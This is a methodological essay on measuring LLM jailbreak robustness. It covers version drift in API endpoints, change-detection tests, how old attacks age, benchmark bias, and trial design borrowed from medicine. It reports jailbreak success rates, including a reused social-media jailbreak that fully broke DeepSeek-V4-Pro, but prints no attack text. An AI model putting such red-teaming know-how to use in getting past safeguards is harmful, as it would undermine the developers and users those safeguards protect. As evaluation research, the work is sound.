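Testers reach most commercial models through an API, an interface that lets software send requests to a named model. Some of these names are aliases, which the provider can point at a newer version at any time. Others are dated identifiers, which refer to one snapshot. A dated identifier is in effect a promise to keep serving the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Much of the target system lies outside the weights:

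| What can change | Does a dated identifier fix it? |
|---|---|
| Weights | Normally, if the provider keeps its promise |
| System prompt | No, though testers who use the API can usually send their own |
| Input and output filters | Usually not |
| Routing between models | Only if the name stands for a single model |
| Default reasoning effort | Not reliably, so testers should set it themselves |
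| Account-level enforcement | No, because it depends on what the account has done |
| Hardware and serving software | No |

Account-level enforcement is easy to overlook because the testers' own requests trigger it. A provider may treat an account that has sent 500 harmful requests more strictly than a new one, so the last model a team tests through that provider may be better defended than the first.

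*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists several cases of changes to deployed AI systems. In 2025, xAI's Grok ran on the social network X with modified system prompts on three occasions, which xAI blamed on rogue employees or a bad update. In the same year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone found them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Even a version number in a model's name doesn't guarantee that requests go to the same model. In January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a different model with twice as many parameters. Together AI announced the switch in its changelog, but a tester who missed the announcement would have gone on recording results under the old name.

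### Evidence that models change

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) drew attention to drift with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*. They asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 whether each of the same 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1% while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%, so GPT-4 went from 34 points ahead in March to 25 points behind in June.

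When asked whether numbers were prime, the June version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them composite without working through the steps. Half were prime, so answering this way would score about 50%, and the result doesn't necessarily mean GPT-4 had become worse at arithmetic. The June version also answered fewer sensitive questions, which matters more for red-teaming.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the 2023 results came from openly different versions. Those results show how much an update can change, but not that providers update models in secret. A case described in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to showing that. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name, which the provider can point at newer versions. By the second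 test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Chauvin and colleagues looked for unannounced changes by monitoring 189 endpoints (each a single model served by a single provider) every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

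### How the test works

A model assigns a probability to every possible next token before picking one, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record these log probabilities. The values vary slightly between requests even when the model hasn't changed, because they depend on the hardware and on the server's other requests. The test therefore has to distinguish changes in the model from this variation.

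It compares two batches of replies, one from each period. If aᵢ is the average log probability of token i in the first batch, bᵢ is its average in the second, and n is the number of tokens, the distance between the batches is

S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|.

A permutation test shows whether S is larger than chance would produce. The auditor mixes the two batches, splits them at random into two new batches, recalculates S, and repeats this many times. If the model hasn't changed, the real split is no different from a random one. The p-value is the share of random splits with an S at least as large as the S from the real split.

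In an invented example with a single token, four readings from Monday are −0.50, −0.52, −0.49 and −0.51, and four from Friday are −0.60, −0.62, −0.59 and −0.61. The averages differ by 0.10. There are 70 ways to split eight readings into two groups of four, and only the actual split and the same split with the days swapped give a difference that large, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 3%.

At the usual 5% threshold, an hourly test would raise more than one false alarm a day on an endpoint that never changed. For the live monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This rule probably missed smaller changes.

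*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a way to detect model changes using only the text of replies. This is useful because fewer than a quarter of the endpoints the researchers could reach on one large gateway return log probabilities. The method uses prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely, because a tiny change in the model can break the tie. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints this way for 23 days, and eight showed a lasting change. They could match only one of the eight directly to a public announcement, Together AI's Mistral switch.

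### What the monitors can miss

A detected change may have nothing to do with safety. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes an alarm on an endpoint run by the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. (Most of the researchers work at Project VAIL, which runs the monitoring service.) The paper also reports that one company's endpoint for the open-weight model Kimi K2 triggered an alarm at nearly every check, while the developer's own endpoint triggered none. Two teams that test Kimi K2 through different companies may therefore be testing noticeably different systems.

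When a test detects that a system has changed, it doesn't show which part changed. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested services that resell access to other companies' models. Changing the system prompt or the settings sometimes triggered their test, even when the model was the same.

The more serious problem for red-teamers is that these monitors miss some changes to safeguards, because they send harmless prompts, such as a single letter or a request to pick a number. If a provider tightens its filter on biology questions, the success rate of biology attacks could halve while the answer to "x" stays the same and every monitor reports a stable endpoint.

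### Attacks age unevenly

When testers report a successful attack, the developer can train the model to refuse it or add a filter that blocks it. A retest with the same attack then favours that developer over one who never received the report.

After the hijacking competition, Dziemian and colleagues gave each partner lab the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight models. Only the British and American government institutes received the full set. If someone replays the attacks next year, the results will depend partly on how each lab used the attacks it received, and a lab whose models were often hijacked will have had more examples to learn from.

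In a hypothetical case, two models each fail on 60% of a saved set of attacks and on 20% of new ones. One developer receives the saved set and blocks most of it without making its model more robust overall. That model now fails on 5% of the saved attacks and the other still fails on 60%, but both still fail on 20% of new attacks. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing every update on both a fixed set of requests and a fresh one. If a model improves only on the fixed set, its developer has probably patched the known weaknesses one by one.

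Old attacks can succeed less often even when a model hasn't been patched, though. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on the same models they had broken, many failed. For the Claude and GPT models, the success rate on replay was 50% or more. If 55 of 100 saved attacks still work on one of these models a year later, the model may not have changed. To account for this, testers can replay each attack several times soon after its discovery and compare later results with the success rate from those first replays.

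Some attacks remain effective against newer models. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model refused every harmful request that the testers made directly. They then tried a jailbreak that someone had written for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared on social media. It worked without modification, with a success rate of 100% across all the domains they tested, and took about 15 minutes of effort.

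Old attacks succeeded far less often against two Claude models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, well-known static attacks succeeded on 0.17% of 46,956 attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. A comparison based on old public attacks would show a very large gap between these models and DeepSeek's. The gap would be real for attackers who copy attacks they find online, but it would largely reflect how thoroughly each developer had blocked known attacks.

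Struppek and colleagues note that nobody can patch an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. But they ran their tests through DeepSeek's own API, where the company could still add a filter. If it did, a retest through the API would show an improvement that the downloaded copies don't have.

### Benchmarks built from the models' own failures

Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks, which form a benchmark. Like any set of attacks chosen because they worked on particular models, this benchmark puts those models at a disadvantage when they are compared with a model that was not used to choose the attacks.

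Suppose a benchmark contains 200 attacks developed against each of the 13 models in a competition. One of those models fails on half of its own 200 attacks and on 10% of the other 2,400, so its overall failure rate is 340 out of 2,600, or 13.1%. An equally robust model that wasn't in the competition has no attacks of its own in the set and fails on 10%. It looks about a quarter safer only because nobody developed attacks against it.

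Against Gemini 3 Pro, one such newcomer, 16% of the benchmark's attacks worked, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The bias is too small to explain the gap. With a limit of nine attacks per model in each of the 41 scenarios, at most 369 of the 2,679 came from successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 369 worked on that model again, about 36% of the rest must have worked too, more than twice Gemini 3 Pro's overall rate. Google isn't among the partner labs the paper names, so there is no sign that it had trained on these attacks.

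The same benchmark gave 30% for the version of Kimi K2 that reasons before answering and 35% for the version that doesn't. Only the reasoning version had been in the competition, so the bias worked against it and the real gap may be wider than 5 points.

One way to prevent this bias is to exclude models used to develop the attacks from the comparison. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, adopted this rule for a comparison of eight open-weight models. After running the tests, they discovered that they had broken the rule, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had helped write the prompts for one attack and was also in the comparison under a slightly different name. MLCommons is an industry consortium, and several of the researchers work for companies that develop AI models.

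They kept the model in and calculated how much the error could matter. If 11 attacks contribute equally to an overall rate R, and the tainted one succeeded every time, the average over the other ten is (11R − 1)/10, which is (1 − R)/10 lower than R. For a model with a rate of 30%, removing the attack could lower the rate by at most 7 percentage points, to 23%.

The calculation covers only that one attack. Maple and colleagues had also used the Qwen model, along with two others, to choose the most effective settings for the attacks in general. The other ten attacks may therefore work unusually well against the Qwen model, and the formula puts no limit on that effect. For the next version, Maple and colleagues plan to compare the underlying models instead of the names.

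### Comparing a March test with a November test

Medical researchers face a related problem in platform trials, in which several treatments share one control group and new treatments can join during the trial. If a drug joins in the second year, patients who entered the control group earlier could not have been assigned to it, so *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* calls them non-concurrent controls.

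Including those earlier patients makes the comparison more precise, especially for drugs that join late. But *Developing generic templates to shape the future* explains that including them introduces bias if the patients, the standard of care or the way doctors assess the outcome have changed in the meantime. In red-teaming, the testers, the attacks in circulation and the judge can also change.

In an invented example, a team tests model A in March and records a success rate of 10%. It tests model B in November and records 18%. The 8-point gap may come from the models or from eight months of progress in attacking them. Fortunately, the team also attacked a fixed reference model both times:

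| | March | November |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | – |
| Model B | – | 18% |
| Reference model | 20% | 30% |

The reference model didn't change, so its higher rate in November must come from the testers, the attacks, the judge or chance. If those influences affected B in the same way, the team can estimate what B would have scored in March. But "in the same way" has several meanings:

| Assumed effect of the later date | B's estimated rate in March |
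|---|---|
| Adds 10 points to every model's rate | 8% |
| Multiplies every model's rate by 1.5 | 12% |
| Multiplies every model's odds by 1.71 | 11.4% |

B looks slightly safer than A under the first assumption and slightly weaker under the other two. The data can't show which assumption is right, so they don't settle which model is safer. The team can still conclude that most of the 8-point gap probably came from the date.

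The correction also adds uncertainty because it uses four measured rates instead of two. If each rate comes from 400 independent attempts, the correction under the first assumption widens the margin of error on the difference from ±4.8 to ±7.6 percentage points.

A good reference model has to stay the same, so an open-weight model on the team's own servers is the natural choice. The success rate of attacks on it also needs room to rise. If 95% of attempts already worked in March, better attacks could raise that rate by at most five percentage points. The hardest condition to meet is that progress in attacking the reference model resembles progress in attacking A and B. If attackers spent the summer learning to get past a new kind of filter that only the commercial models have, results on the reference model won't reflect that progress. Retesting A itself avoids this assumption if A is still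 available unchanged in November.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* compares models attacked in two rounds, some months apart. The first round covered Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and the second used the same requests against the newer Fable 5.1. The same panel of five judge models scored both rounds. Fable 5.1, the newest model, looked the weakest on the two kinds of attack that all three models faced, with an attack success rate of 8.2%, compared with 5.8% for Opus 4.8 and 2.7% for Fable 5.

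However, the second round used a newer model to write the attacks. According to the study, a better attacker can't explain the whole difference between the two Fable models, because it should have raised success rates by similar proportions under one-shot persuasion and adaptive search. Instead, the rate rose from 0.4% to 7.6% under one-shot persuasion, but only from 5.0% to 8.8% under adaptive search. Success on child-safety requests under adaptive search fell by almost half.

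The second observation is more convincing than the first, because the new attacker might be better at persuasion than at search. The decline in Fable 5.1's resistance to persuasion is probably real, given its size, but the exact ratio is doubtful. Attacking Fable 5 again with the new attacker would settle the question. The study acknowledges this but doesn't include the test.

### When effort shifts during a test

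Drift can also bias a comparison within a single campaign. According to *Optimal allocation strategies in platform trials with continuous endpoints*, a time trend distorts the results if the share of patients assigned to each treatment also changes over time.

Suppose two equally safe models, A and B, break on 5% of attempts in the first half of a competition and 10% in the second half, because the attackers improve. If A receives 80% of its attempts in the first half and B only 20%, A breaks on 6% of attempts overall and B on 9%.

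The usual remedy is to include the time period in the analysis. Krotka, Posch and colleagues (2025) develop such models for drug trials in *Statistical Modeling to Adjust for Time Trends in Adaptive Platform Trials*. A red team could add a term for the week of each attempt to the hierarchical model described earlier, so that it compares A and B within each week. This works only if both models received enough attempts in the same weeks, and it assumes that changes from week to week affected both equally.

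### Testing in a way that limits drift

A team can avoid most of these corrections by interleaving its tests, which means alternating between models throughout the campaign. Software attackers can switch models at every attempt. With human testers, the team can limit carryover by having some attack model A and others attack model B each day.

Interleaving tests of the two models makes it easier to notice when a provider changes one of them. If the attack success rate against B drops on Thursday and the rate against A doesn't, the testers are an unlikely cause.

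A short testing window also makes a change during the test less likely. The endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues monitored in 2025 changed 0.86 times a year on average. At that rate, a two-week test of ten endpoints has a 28% chance of including at least one change, and an eight-week test has a 73% chance. The rate varied between providers, from no detected changes at OpenAI to 2.2 a year per endpoint at the hosting company Fireworks.

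For every attempt, the team should log the time, the full model identifier, the provider, the settings and any version information the API returns. For open-weight models, it should also record exactly which file it ran. Models can also become unavailable. Maple and colleagues selected ten models but lost two when Together AI changed its offering shortly afterwards.

The team can repeat a small set of sentinel prompts every day to detect unannounced changes. Some of these need to be harmful or borderline, because harmless prompts can detect a change in the weights but not in the filters. The most useful sentinels are attacks that succeed about half the time, since their success rate has room to rise or fall clearly. The team should keep the sentinels private, because a developer who sees them may patch only those prompts.

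*RADE* suggests a simple measure of change between version t and the next:

D = Pr[ gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x) ].

Here g is the type of outcome, such as an answer or a refusal, and D is the share of prompts for which it differs. D is rarely zero even without an update, because models don't always answer the same way twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that in the 2023 study of ChatGPT, the same version gave different answers to 2.8% of repeated questions in one case and 7.0% in another. D also doesn't measure the direction of change. If 10 of 200 prompts switch from refusal to answer and another 10 switch the other way, D is 10% even though the number of refusals hasn't changed.

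The team should decide before it starts how to handle updates during the test, as it should for suspended accounts. It could restart the comparison, or treat the versions before and after the update as separate systems and report their results separately. Interleaving makes the second option more useful. If the team in the running example had alternated between A and B, it would have had about 75 attempts on each when the filters changed, enough for a small but fair comparison. Because it tested A first, it had no attempts on B from the same period.

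Published results should carry an expiry date. At 0.86 changes a year, the chance that an endpoint is unchanged is about 81% after three months, 65% after six and 42% after a year. Dziemian and colleagues plan to update their benchmark every quarter, which fits these figures reasonably well. A result should expire sooner if there is a new version or a clear shift in the sentinels.

A downloaded open-weight model stays the same, but attackers keep finding and sharing new ways to break it, so its user can treat last year's attack success rate as a minimum.

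## A trial protocol for comparing models

Most of the problems in the running example came from things the team never decided in advance, such as which model to attack first, how long an attempt could last and what to do if a provider changed its filters. A trial protocol is a written record of these decisions, made before testing starts.

The protocol below and all its numbers are invented, and its models are not those of the running example. An online shop uses model A to run an agent that answers customers and issues refunds. The shop is considering three cheaper models, B, C and D, and wants to know whether any of them is harder to abuse than A.

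### Question and threat model

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists questions to settle before a red-teaming exercise, including what the testers will attack, which threat they are imitating and how they will judge success. The shop's threat model is a dishonest customer with one ordinary account, no inside access and an evening to spend. Staff write 48 attack goals, each an action the shop's rules forbid, such as refunding an order that never existed or revealing another customer's address. The agents work in a copy of the shop with made-up customers, and a program checks the shop's records and the agent's replies after each attempt.

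The shop also has to decide how realistic the test should be. *What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?* traces the choice to Schwartz and Lellouch, who in 1967 distinguished explanatory trials, which test whether a treatment works under controlled conditions, from pragmatic ones, which test whether it works in ordinary care. *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention* gives their example of a drug that patients take for 30 days before radiotherapy to make a tumour more sensitive to it. In an explanatory trial, the comparison patients also wait 30 days for radiotherapy, so the drug is the only difference. In a pragmatic trial, they start radiotherapy at once, as they normally would, so the trial tests whether the drug's benefit outweighs the delay.

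An explanatory red-team trial would switch off every provider's filters and give all the models the same system prompt, to find out which model's training resists attack best. A pragmatic one would test each model as the shop would run it. Most trials mix the two. *Developing a framework for the ethical design and conduct of pragmatic trials* describes PRECIS-2, a tool that scores a trial on each of nine dimensions, from very explanatory to very pragmatic. The shop's trial is pragmatic about the target systems, which keep their filters and default settings, but more explanatory about the attackers, who are hired testers working in supervised sessions.

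The primary estimand is the difference between each cheaper model and A in the share of the 48 goals that an experienced tester reaches within 20 attempts. If a provider suspends the tester's account, the remaining goals in that session count as failures, because the threat model allows only one account.

### What the computer assigns at random

The team randomly assigns models by session, as a compromise between assigning them by goal and by tester. Each of the 64 testers attacks all four models, one per session, in one of the four balanced orders described earlier. If models were assigned by goal, testers would switch models every few minutes and carry their discoveries straight from one to the next. Giving each tester only one model would prevent this but need many more testers.

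The team divides the goals into eight sets of six. A computer assigns 16 testers to each order and gives every tester four different sets, so that testers use each set in eight sessions against each of the four models. The sessions take place on four days within two weeks, and 16 testers attack each model each day, which limits the effect of version drift.

Sessions are also a better unit of evidence than attempts. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial of the attack procedure, not a hundred.

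Random assignment can still go wrong if the person recruiting the testers knows which order comes next. A recruiter who expects D to be weak, and sees that the next order on the list starts with D, might save it for a tester who seems less able. The team prevents this through concealed assignment. Someone with no other role in the trial generates the list and keeps it on a server, which reveals each tester's order only after the tester has enrolled. Testers also see code names instead of the models' names, which guards against bias after assignment.

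### Budget, size and stopping rule

An attempt is one conversation of up to ten messages. Testers have 20 attempts or 30 minutes for each goal, whichever runs out first, so a session of six goals lasts at most three hours. When the program records a success, a supervisor confirms it and the tester moves on to the next goal.

The team first tries these limits on a fifth model with eight testers. It writes a rule beforehand to raise the limit to 40 attempts if the testers reach fewer than 5% of the goals, and to lower it to 10 if they reach more than 60%. The testers reach 9 of 48 goals, or 19%, so the limit stays at 20.

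The shop would switch models if a cheaper one cut the success rate from 20% to 10%. With three comparisons against A, the strictest threshold is 0.05/3, or about 0.017, and the sample-size formula gives

n = (2.39 + 0.84)² × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.10² ≈ 262 goals per model.

Goals in the same session share a tester and a model, so the team assumes a correlation of 0.05 between their outcomes. With six goals per session, the design effect is 1.25, which raises the required sample to about 330 goals per model. The plan has 64 sessions of six goals for each model, or 384 goals, so the team can lose about one session in seven and still have enough.

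Testing ends after the fourth day whatever the results, and nobody sees results by model before then. The team tells the providers about successful attacks only after the last session, since an early report could lead to a patch during the trial. It makes an exception for any flaw that endangers real customers.

### Registering the plan

Before the first session, the team deposits the protocol and the analysis plan in a public registry that records the date. Under the plan, the team will estimate the differences using a hierarchical model with terms for AI model, tester, goal and day, and will correct for the three comparisons using Holm's method. The plan also requires that the analyst see only code letters until the analysis is finished. To keep the goals secret, the team can register a cryptographic hash of the list of goals, a short code that would change if anyone altered the list, and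 publish the list later.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much freedom researchers have without such a plan. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. Across 2,430 reasonable versions of the experiment, which varied the models, the prompts and the treatment of outliers, the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could have made the finding look solid by reporting several models that all agreed.

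Vaccaro's template has researchers specify exact model versions, the full text of prompts and a rule for handling refusals. It also has them report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, because a team could otherwise explore in private and then register whatever worked. A dishonest team can still lie about this, but at greater risk.

Vaccaro argues for registering even experiments that cost a dollar and take 30 seconds, because the low cost lets people run hundreds and report one, though some researchers see little point in it. In red-teaming, this argument applies most strongly to automated attacks. The shop's trial takes up to 768 hours of testers' time, so the team is unlikely to run it twice in secret, but it could easily analyse the data in ten ways and report only one.

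Testers can still explore in a preregistered trial. If they find a new kind of weakness, the team can report it as exploratory and test it properly in a later trial.

### Lost sessions and analysis as assigned

The trial produces these results, with intervals from the simple formula widened for the design effect:

| Model | Goals assigned | Goals with a result | Goals reached | Success rate | Difference from A, in points (95% interval) |
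|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 384 | 384 | 77 | 20.1% | – |
| B | 384 | 384 | 42 | 10.9% | −9.1 (−14.8 to −3.4) |
| C | 384 | 372 | 69 | 18.5% | −1.5 (−7.8 to 4.8) |
| D | 384 | 384 | 55 | 14.3% | −5.7 (−11.7 to 0.2) |

Only B is significantly harder to abuse than A. Its p-value is about 0.002, below Holm's first threshold of 0.017, while D's is 0.06, above its threshold of 0.025. D may well be safer than A too, but the trial was too small to establish it. To check for carryover, the team looks at each tester's first session alone. In those sessions, testers reached 18 of 96 goals on A and 10 of 96 on B. The gap of 8 points is similar to the gap across all sessions, but its interval is much wider.

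Twelve results are missing for C because two testers fell ill and missed their sessions. The plan allows the team to repeat sessions interrupted by a provider's outage, but not to replace testers who drop out. With all 384 results, C's count would be anywhere from 69 to 81, or 18.0% to 21.1%.

D raises a different problem because testers gave up halfway through 16 of its 64 sessions. In those sessions they reached only 3 of the 48 goals they tried, compared with 52 of 288 (18.1%) in the other 48 sessions. Dropping the unfinished sessions would shrink the gap between D and A from 5.7 points to 2.0, because testers gave up mostly when they were failing.

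Medical researchers avoid this by analysing all patients in the groups they were originally assigned to, a method called intention to treat. For D, this means keeping all 384 goals and counting the untried ones as failures, which gives 14.3%.

In *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, Cashin, Hansford and colleagues distinguish this effect of assignment from the per-protocol effect, which is the effect if everyone had followed the plan. Estimating the per-protocol effect requires extra assumptions. If the 16 testers had carried on and succeeded at the same rate as before, they would have reached about 3 more goals, and D's rate would have been 15.1%. It is reasonable to guess that their success rate would have stayed the same, but random assignment doesn't guarantee it, because the testers chose when to stop.

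### Showing that a model is no worse

C's result does not show that C is as safe as A. The interval runs from 7.8 points better to 4.8 points worse, and a very small trial would show no significant difference between almost any two models.

A superiority trial tests whether one option is better than another. An equivalence trial tests whether the difference is smaller than a fixed margin in both directions, and a non-inferiority trial tests only whether the new option, if worse, is worse by less than the margin. The shop cares about non-inferiority for C, which costs much less than A. Suppose the shop registered a margin of 5 points in advance. The upper end of the interval is 4.8, so C passes, though it would fail an equivalence test with the same margin because it might be up to 7.8 points better.

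This pass is fragile. C's average suggests that the two missing testers would have reached about 2 of their 12 goals. If they had reached 4, the upper limit would be 5.2 points and C would fail.

An automated test can give a firmer answer. In another invented case, software makes 3,000 independent attempts on an old model and 3,000 on its replacement, and 60 succeed against each, or 2%. The developer has set a margin of 1 point. The standard error of the difference is

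√(2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 3,000) ≈ 0.36 points,

so the 95% interval runs from −0.7 to +0.7 points. The upper limit is below 1, so the claim of non-inferiority holds. If the replacement had broken 72 times instead of 60, the upper limit would be 1.1 points and the claim would fail, even though the difference between 60 and 72 is not statistically significant. It would also fail with the original counts if the attempts were correlated and the design effect were 2.9, which would stretch the interval to 1.2 points either way.

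Even with 3,000 attempts, the test has only about an 80% chance of passing if both models have a true rate of 2%.

No formula can supply the margin. Even a one-point margin allows the success rate to rise by half, from 2% to 3%. Increases within the margin can also add up. If each new version is half a point worse than the last and passes against it, six updates take the rate from 2% to 5%. Comparing every version with the original prevents this.

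A weak test makes non-inferiority easy to claim, because attackers who can't break any model will find them all equally safe. Kaur recommends measuring how often the procedure detects a real problem by running it on a positive control, a model already known to be capable of the harmful behaviour. The procedure also has to succeed less often against acceptably safe models. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign breaks unsafe models 90% of the time and safe ones 10% of the time, so a campaign is nine times as likely to fail against a safe model as against an unsafe one. If it broke safe models 85% of the time, failure would be only one and a half times as likely.

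Sloppy testing has a similar effect. Suppose the true rates are 20% for A and 28% for C, but a software fault sends a quarter of each model's sessions to the other one. Analyzing the sessions as assigned would then give expected rates of 22% and 26%, half the true gap. The smaller gap makes it harder to show a difference and much too easy to conclude that there isn't one. A team that claims non-inferiority should therefore check that a per-protocol analysis leads to the same conclusion.

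### A reporting checklist

Medical journals use a common checklist for reports of randomised trials. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, set out the latest version, which has 30 items and a diagram that tracks participants through the trial. Most of it transfers easily to red-teaming:

| CONSORT topic (item numbers) | What a red-team report should give |
|---|---|
| Registration and protocol (2, 3) | When and where the team registered its plan, and how to read it |
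| Data sharing (4) | Logs of every attempt, with restricted access to dangerous text |
| Funding and interests (5) | Who paid or supplied access, who sells testing, and what part funders played |
| Design and changes (9, 10) | Crossover or separate testers, type of claim, any margin, and every departure from the plan |
| Testers (12) | How the team chose them and how well they knew each model |
| Target systems (13, 24) | Versions, settings, system prompts and filters, as planned and as tested |
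| Outcome (14) | Success rule, attempts per goal, and the judge's error rates on each model |
| Size and stopping (16) | The calculation behind the sample size and the rule for ending the test |
| Assignment and blinding (17–20) | Who generated the order, who could see it, and who knew the models' names |
| Losses (22) | Sessions assigned, held, abandoned and analysed for each model |
| Results (26) | Successes and totals, with the difference, the ratio and their intervals |
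| Limitations (30) | Likely biases, imprecision, and how far the result applies elsewhere |

Under the results item, the shop would report that B's success rate was 9.1 percentage points lower than A's and that it was 0.55 times A's.

A complete report can still describe a bad trial, and Hopewell and colleagues say that the checklist is not a measure of quality. But the checklist seems to improve reporting. In a review of 16,604 trials that they cite, journals that endorsed CONSORT reported 25 of 27 items more completely than other journals. Journals that endorse it may be more careful anyway, so the review doesn't prove that the checklist caused the difference.

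### How far practice follows the proposals

Kaur makes the most direct proposal for red-teaming. Before deciding whether to release a model, a developer would register the categories of harm, the rates it hopes to detect, the sampling method and the criteria for its decision. The developer would then fill in a template with exact counts, the unit of analysis, the correlation between prompts and the strongest claim that the test supports.

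Current practice falls well short of this. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading developers and found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact total. None of the documents reported how far prompts or answers were correlated. Even exact counts can be ambiguous. Anthropic reported in its model card for Claude 2, an old model, that 4 of 328 prompts led to an answer worse than a standard refusal. But it sampled five answers per prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't say how many of those were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per answer.

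Researchers also face little pressure to register their plans. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that venues for AI research don't require preregistration and argues that they should. Vaccaro's proposal covers behavioural experiments with AI agents in general, so a red team would have to add its own rules for effort and for assigning testers.

Standardisation has progressed further than preregistration. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduced version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, an earlier version of the one described in the last section. The benchmark applied the same attacks and the same automated judge to 39 text models and measured how far each model's safety score fell under attack. Scores fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points, and 35 of the 39 models received a lower grade.

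A shared test of this kind fixes many of the choices that make results hard to compare, but the drop in a model's safety score under attack is a poor basis for ranking. A model that drops from 95 to 80 falls further than one that drops from 50 to 45, even though it is much safer both before and during the attack.

Brundage and colleagues propose independent audits that follow a standard process but let auditors choose their own methods and measures. They also want rules to stop developers from shopping around for a favourable auditor. Registering comparisons would also help prevent this, because readers could see which ones a developer had commissioned but never published.

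### Data from testers who chose freely

Most large red-team datasets come from competitions in which people chose which model to attack. Medical researchers often have similar data, such as hospital records, and no prospect of a trial. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) gives the example of COVID-19 vaccines. Manufacturers were unlikely to run large trials against each other's products, so researchers compared the vaccines using routine health data.

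*Implementation of the trial emulation approach in medical research* credits the method to Hernán and Robins, who set it out in 2016. Researchers first write a protocol for the trial they would have liked to run, called the target trial. They then explain how they will use existing data to emulate each part of the protocol, including who is eligible, when follow-up starts and what counts as the outcome.

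This prevents some serious mistakes. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis in which long-term users of statins, a common heart drug, had 77% lower odds of lung cancer than non-users. The analysis counted people as long-term users only if they took the drug for over four years, so it used later events to assign people to groups. It also included people who were already taking statins when the study began. A later analysis compared people who had just started statins with similar people who hadn't, and found practically no effect on cancer.

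Analysts can make the same mistake with competition logs. To exclude half-hearted efforts, an analyst might keep only the goals on which a tester made at least ten attempts. Consider the earlier example of a model that breaks half the time on 10 goals and never on the other 90. Testers almost always succeed on the 10 weak goals before the tenth attempt, so the filter removes those goals, and the share of goals on which testers succeed falls from 10% to nearly zero. A target trial would count every goal from the tester's first attempt, however soon the tester stopped.

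The analyst then has to adjust for differences in who attacked each model. In the earlier example of experts and novices, the pooled rates made A look weaker because more experts attacked it. Giving both groups equal weight for each model yields 3.5% for A (the average of 6% and 1%) and 7% for B, which restores the correct order. The analyst should do the same for goals, since testers may attempt harder ones on one model than on the other.

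The adjustment corrects only for differences the analyst has measured. Past successes measure skill only roughly, and two testers labelled "expert" may differ greatly. The E-value is how strong a hidden factor would need to be to explain the whole gap. For a ratio of 2, it is 2 + √(2 × 1), or about 3.4. Hidden skill would have to raise the success rate at least 3.4-fold and be at least 3.4 times as common among B's attackers as among A's. Skill differences of that size are ordinary in a public competition where most people break nothing, so the result depends on how unevenly the best testers are divided between the two models.

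Comparing the two models only among testers who attacked both removes any constant difference in skill, but not the effects of practice or carryover.

The 2025 TARGET statement, by Cashin and colleagues, gives 21 items for reporting observational studies that emulate a trial. Authors should state the assumptions they need because treatment wasn't randomised, and avoid phrases such as "emulated trial" that could make readers think it was. Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, objects even to "emulation", arguing that observational data can't reproduce random assignment or blinding. For red-teaming, emulation is a good way to reanalyse a competition and choose which models to put in a proper trial, but it gives much weaker support for ranking two models with similar rates.

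### Comparing two models through a third

Sometimes no study has tested both of the models a buyer is considering, A and B, but separate studies have tested each alongside the same third model, C. Suppose one team makes 1,000 independent attempts on each of A and C and succeeds on 4% for A and 8% for C. Another team does the same with B and C and succeeds on 6% for B and 12% for C. The second team broke C more often, so it may have been better at attacking, and the difference between 4% and 6% may not mean that A is a third safer than B.

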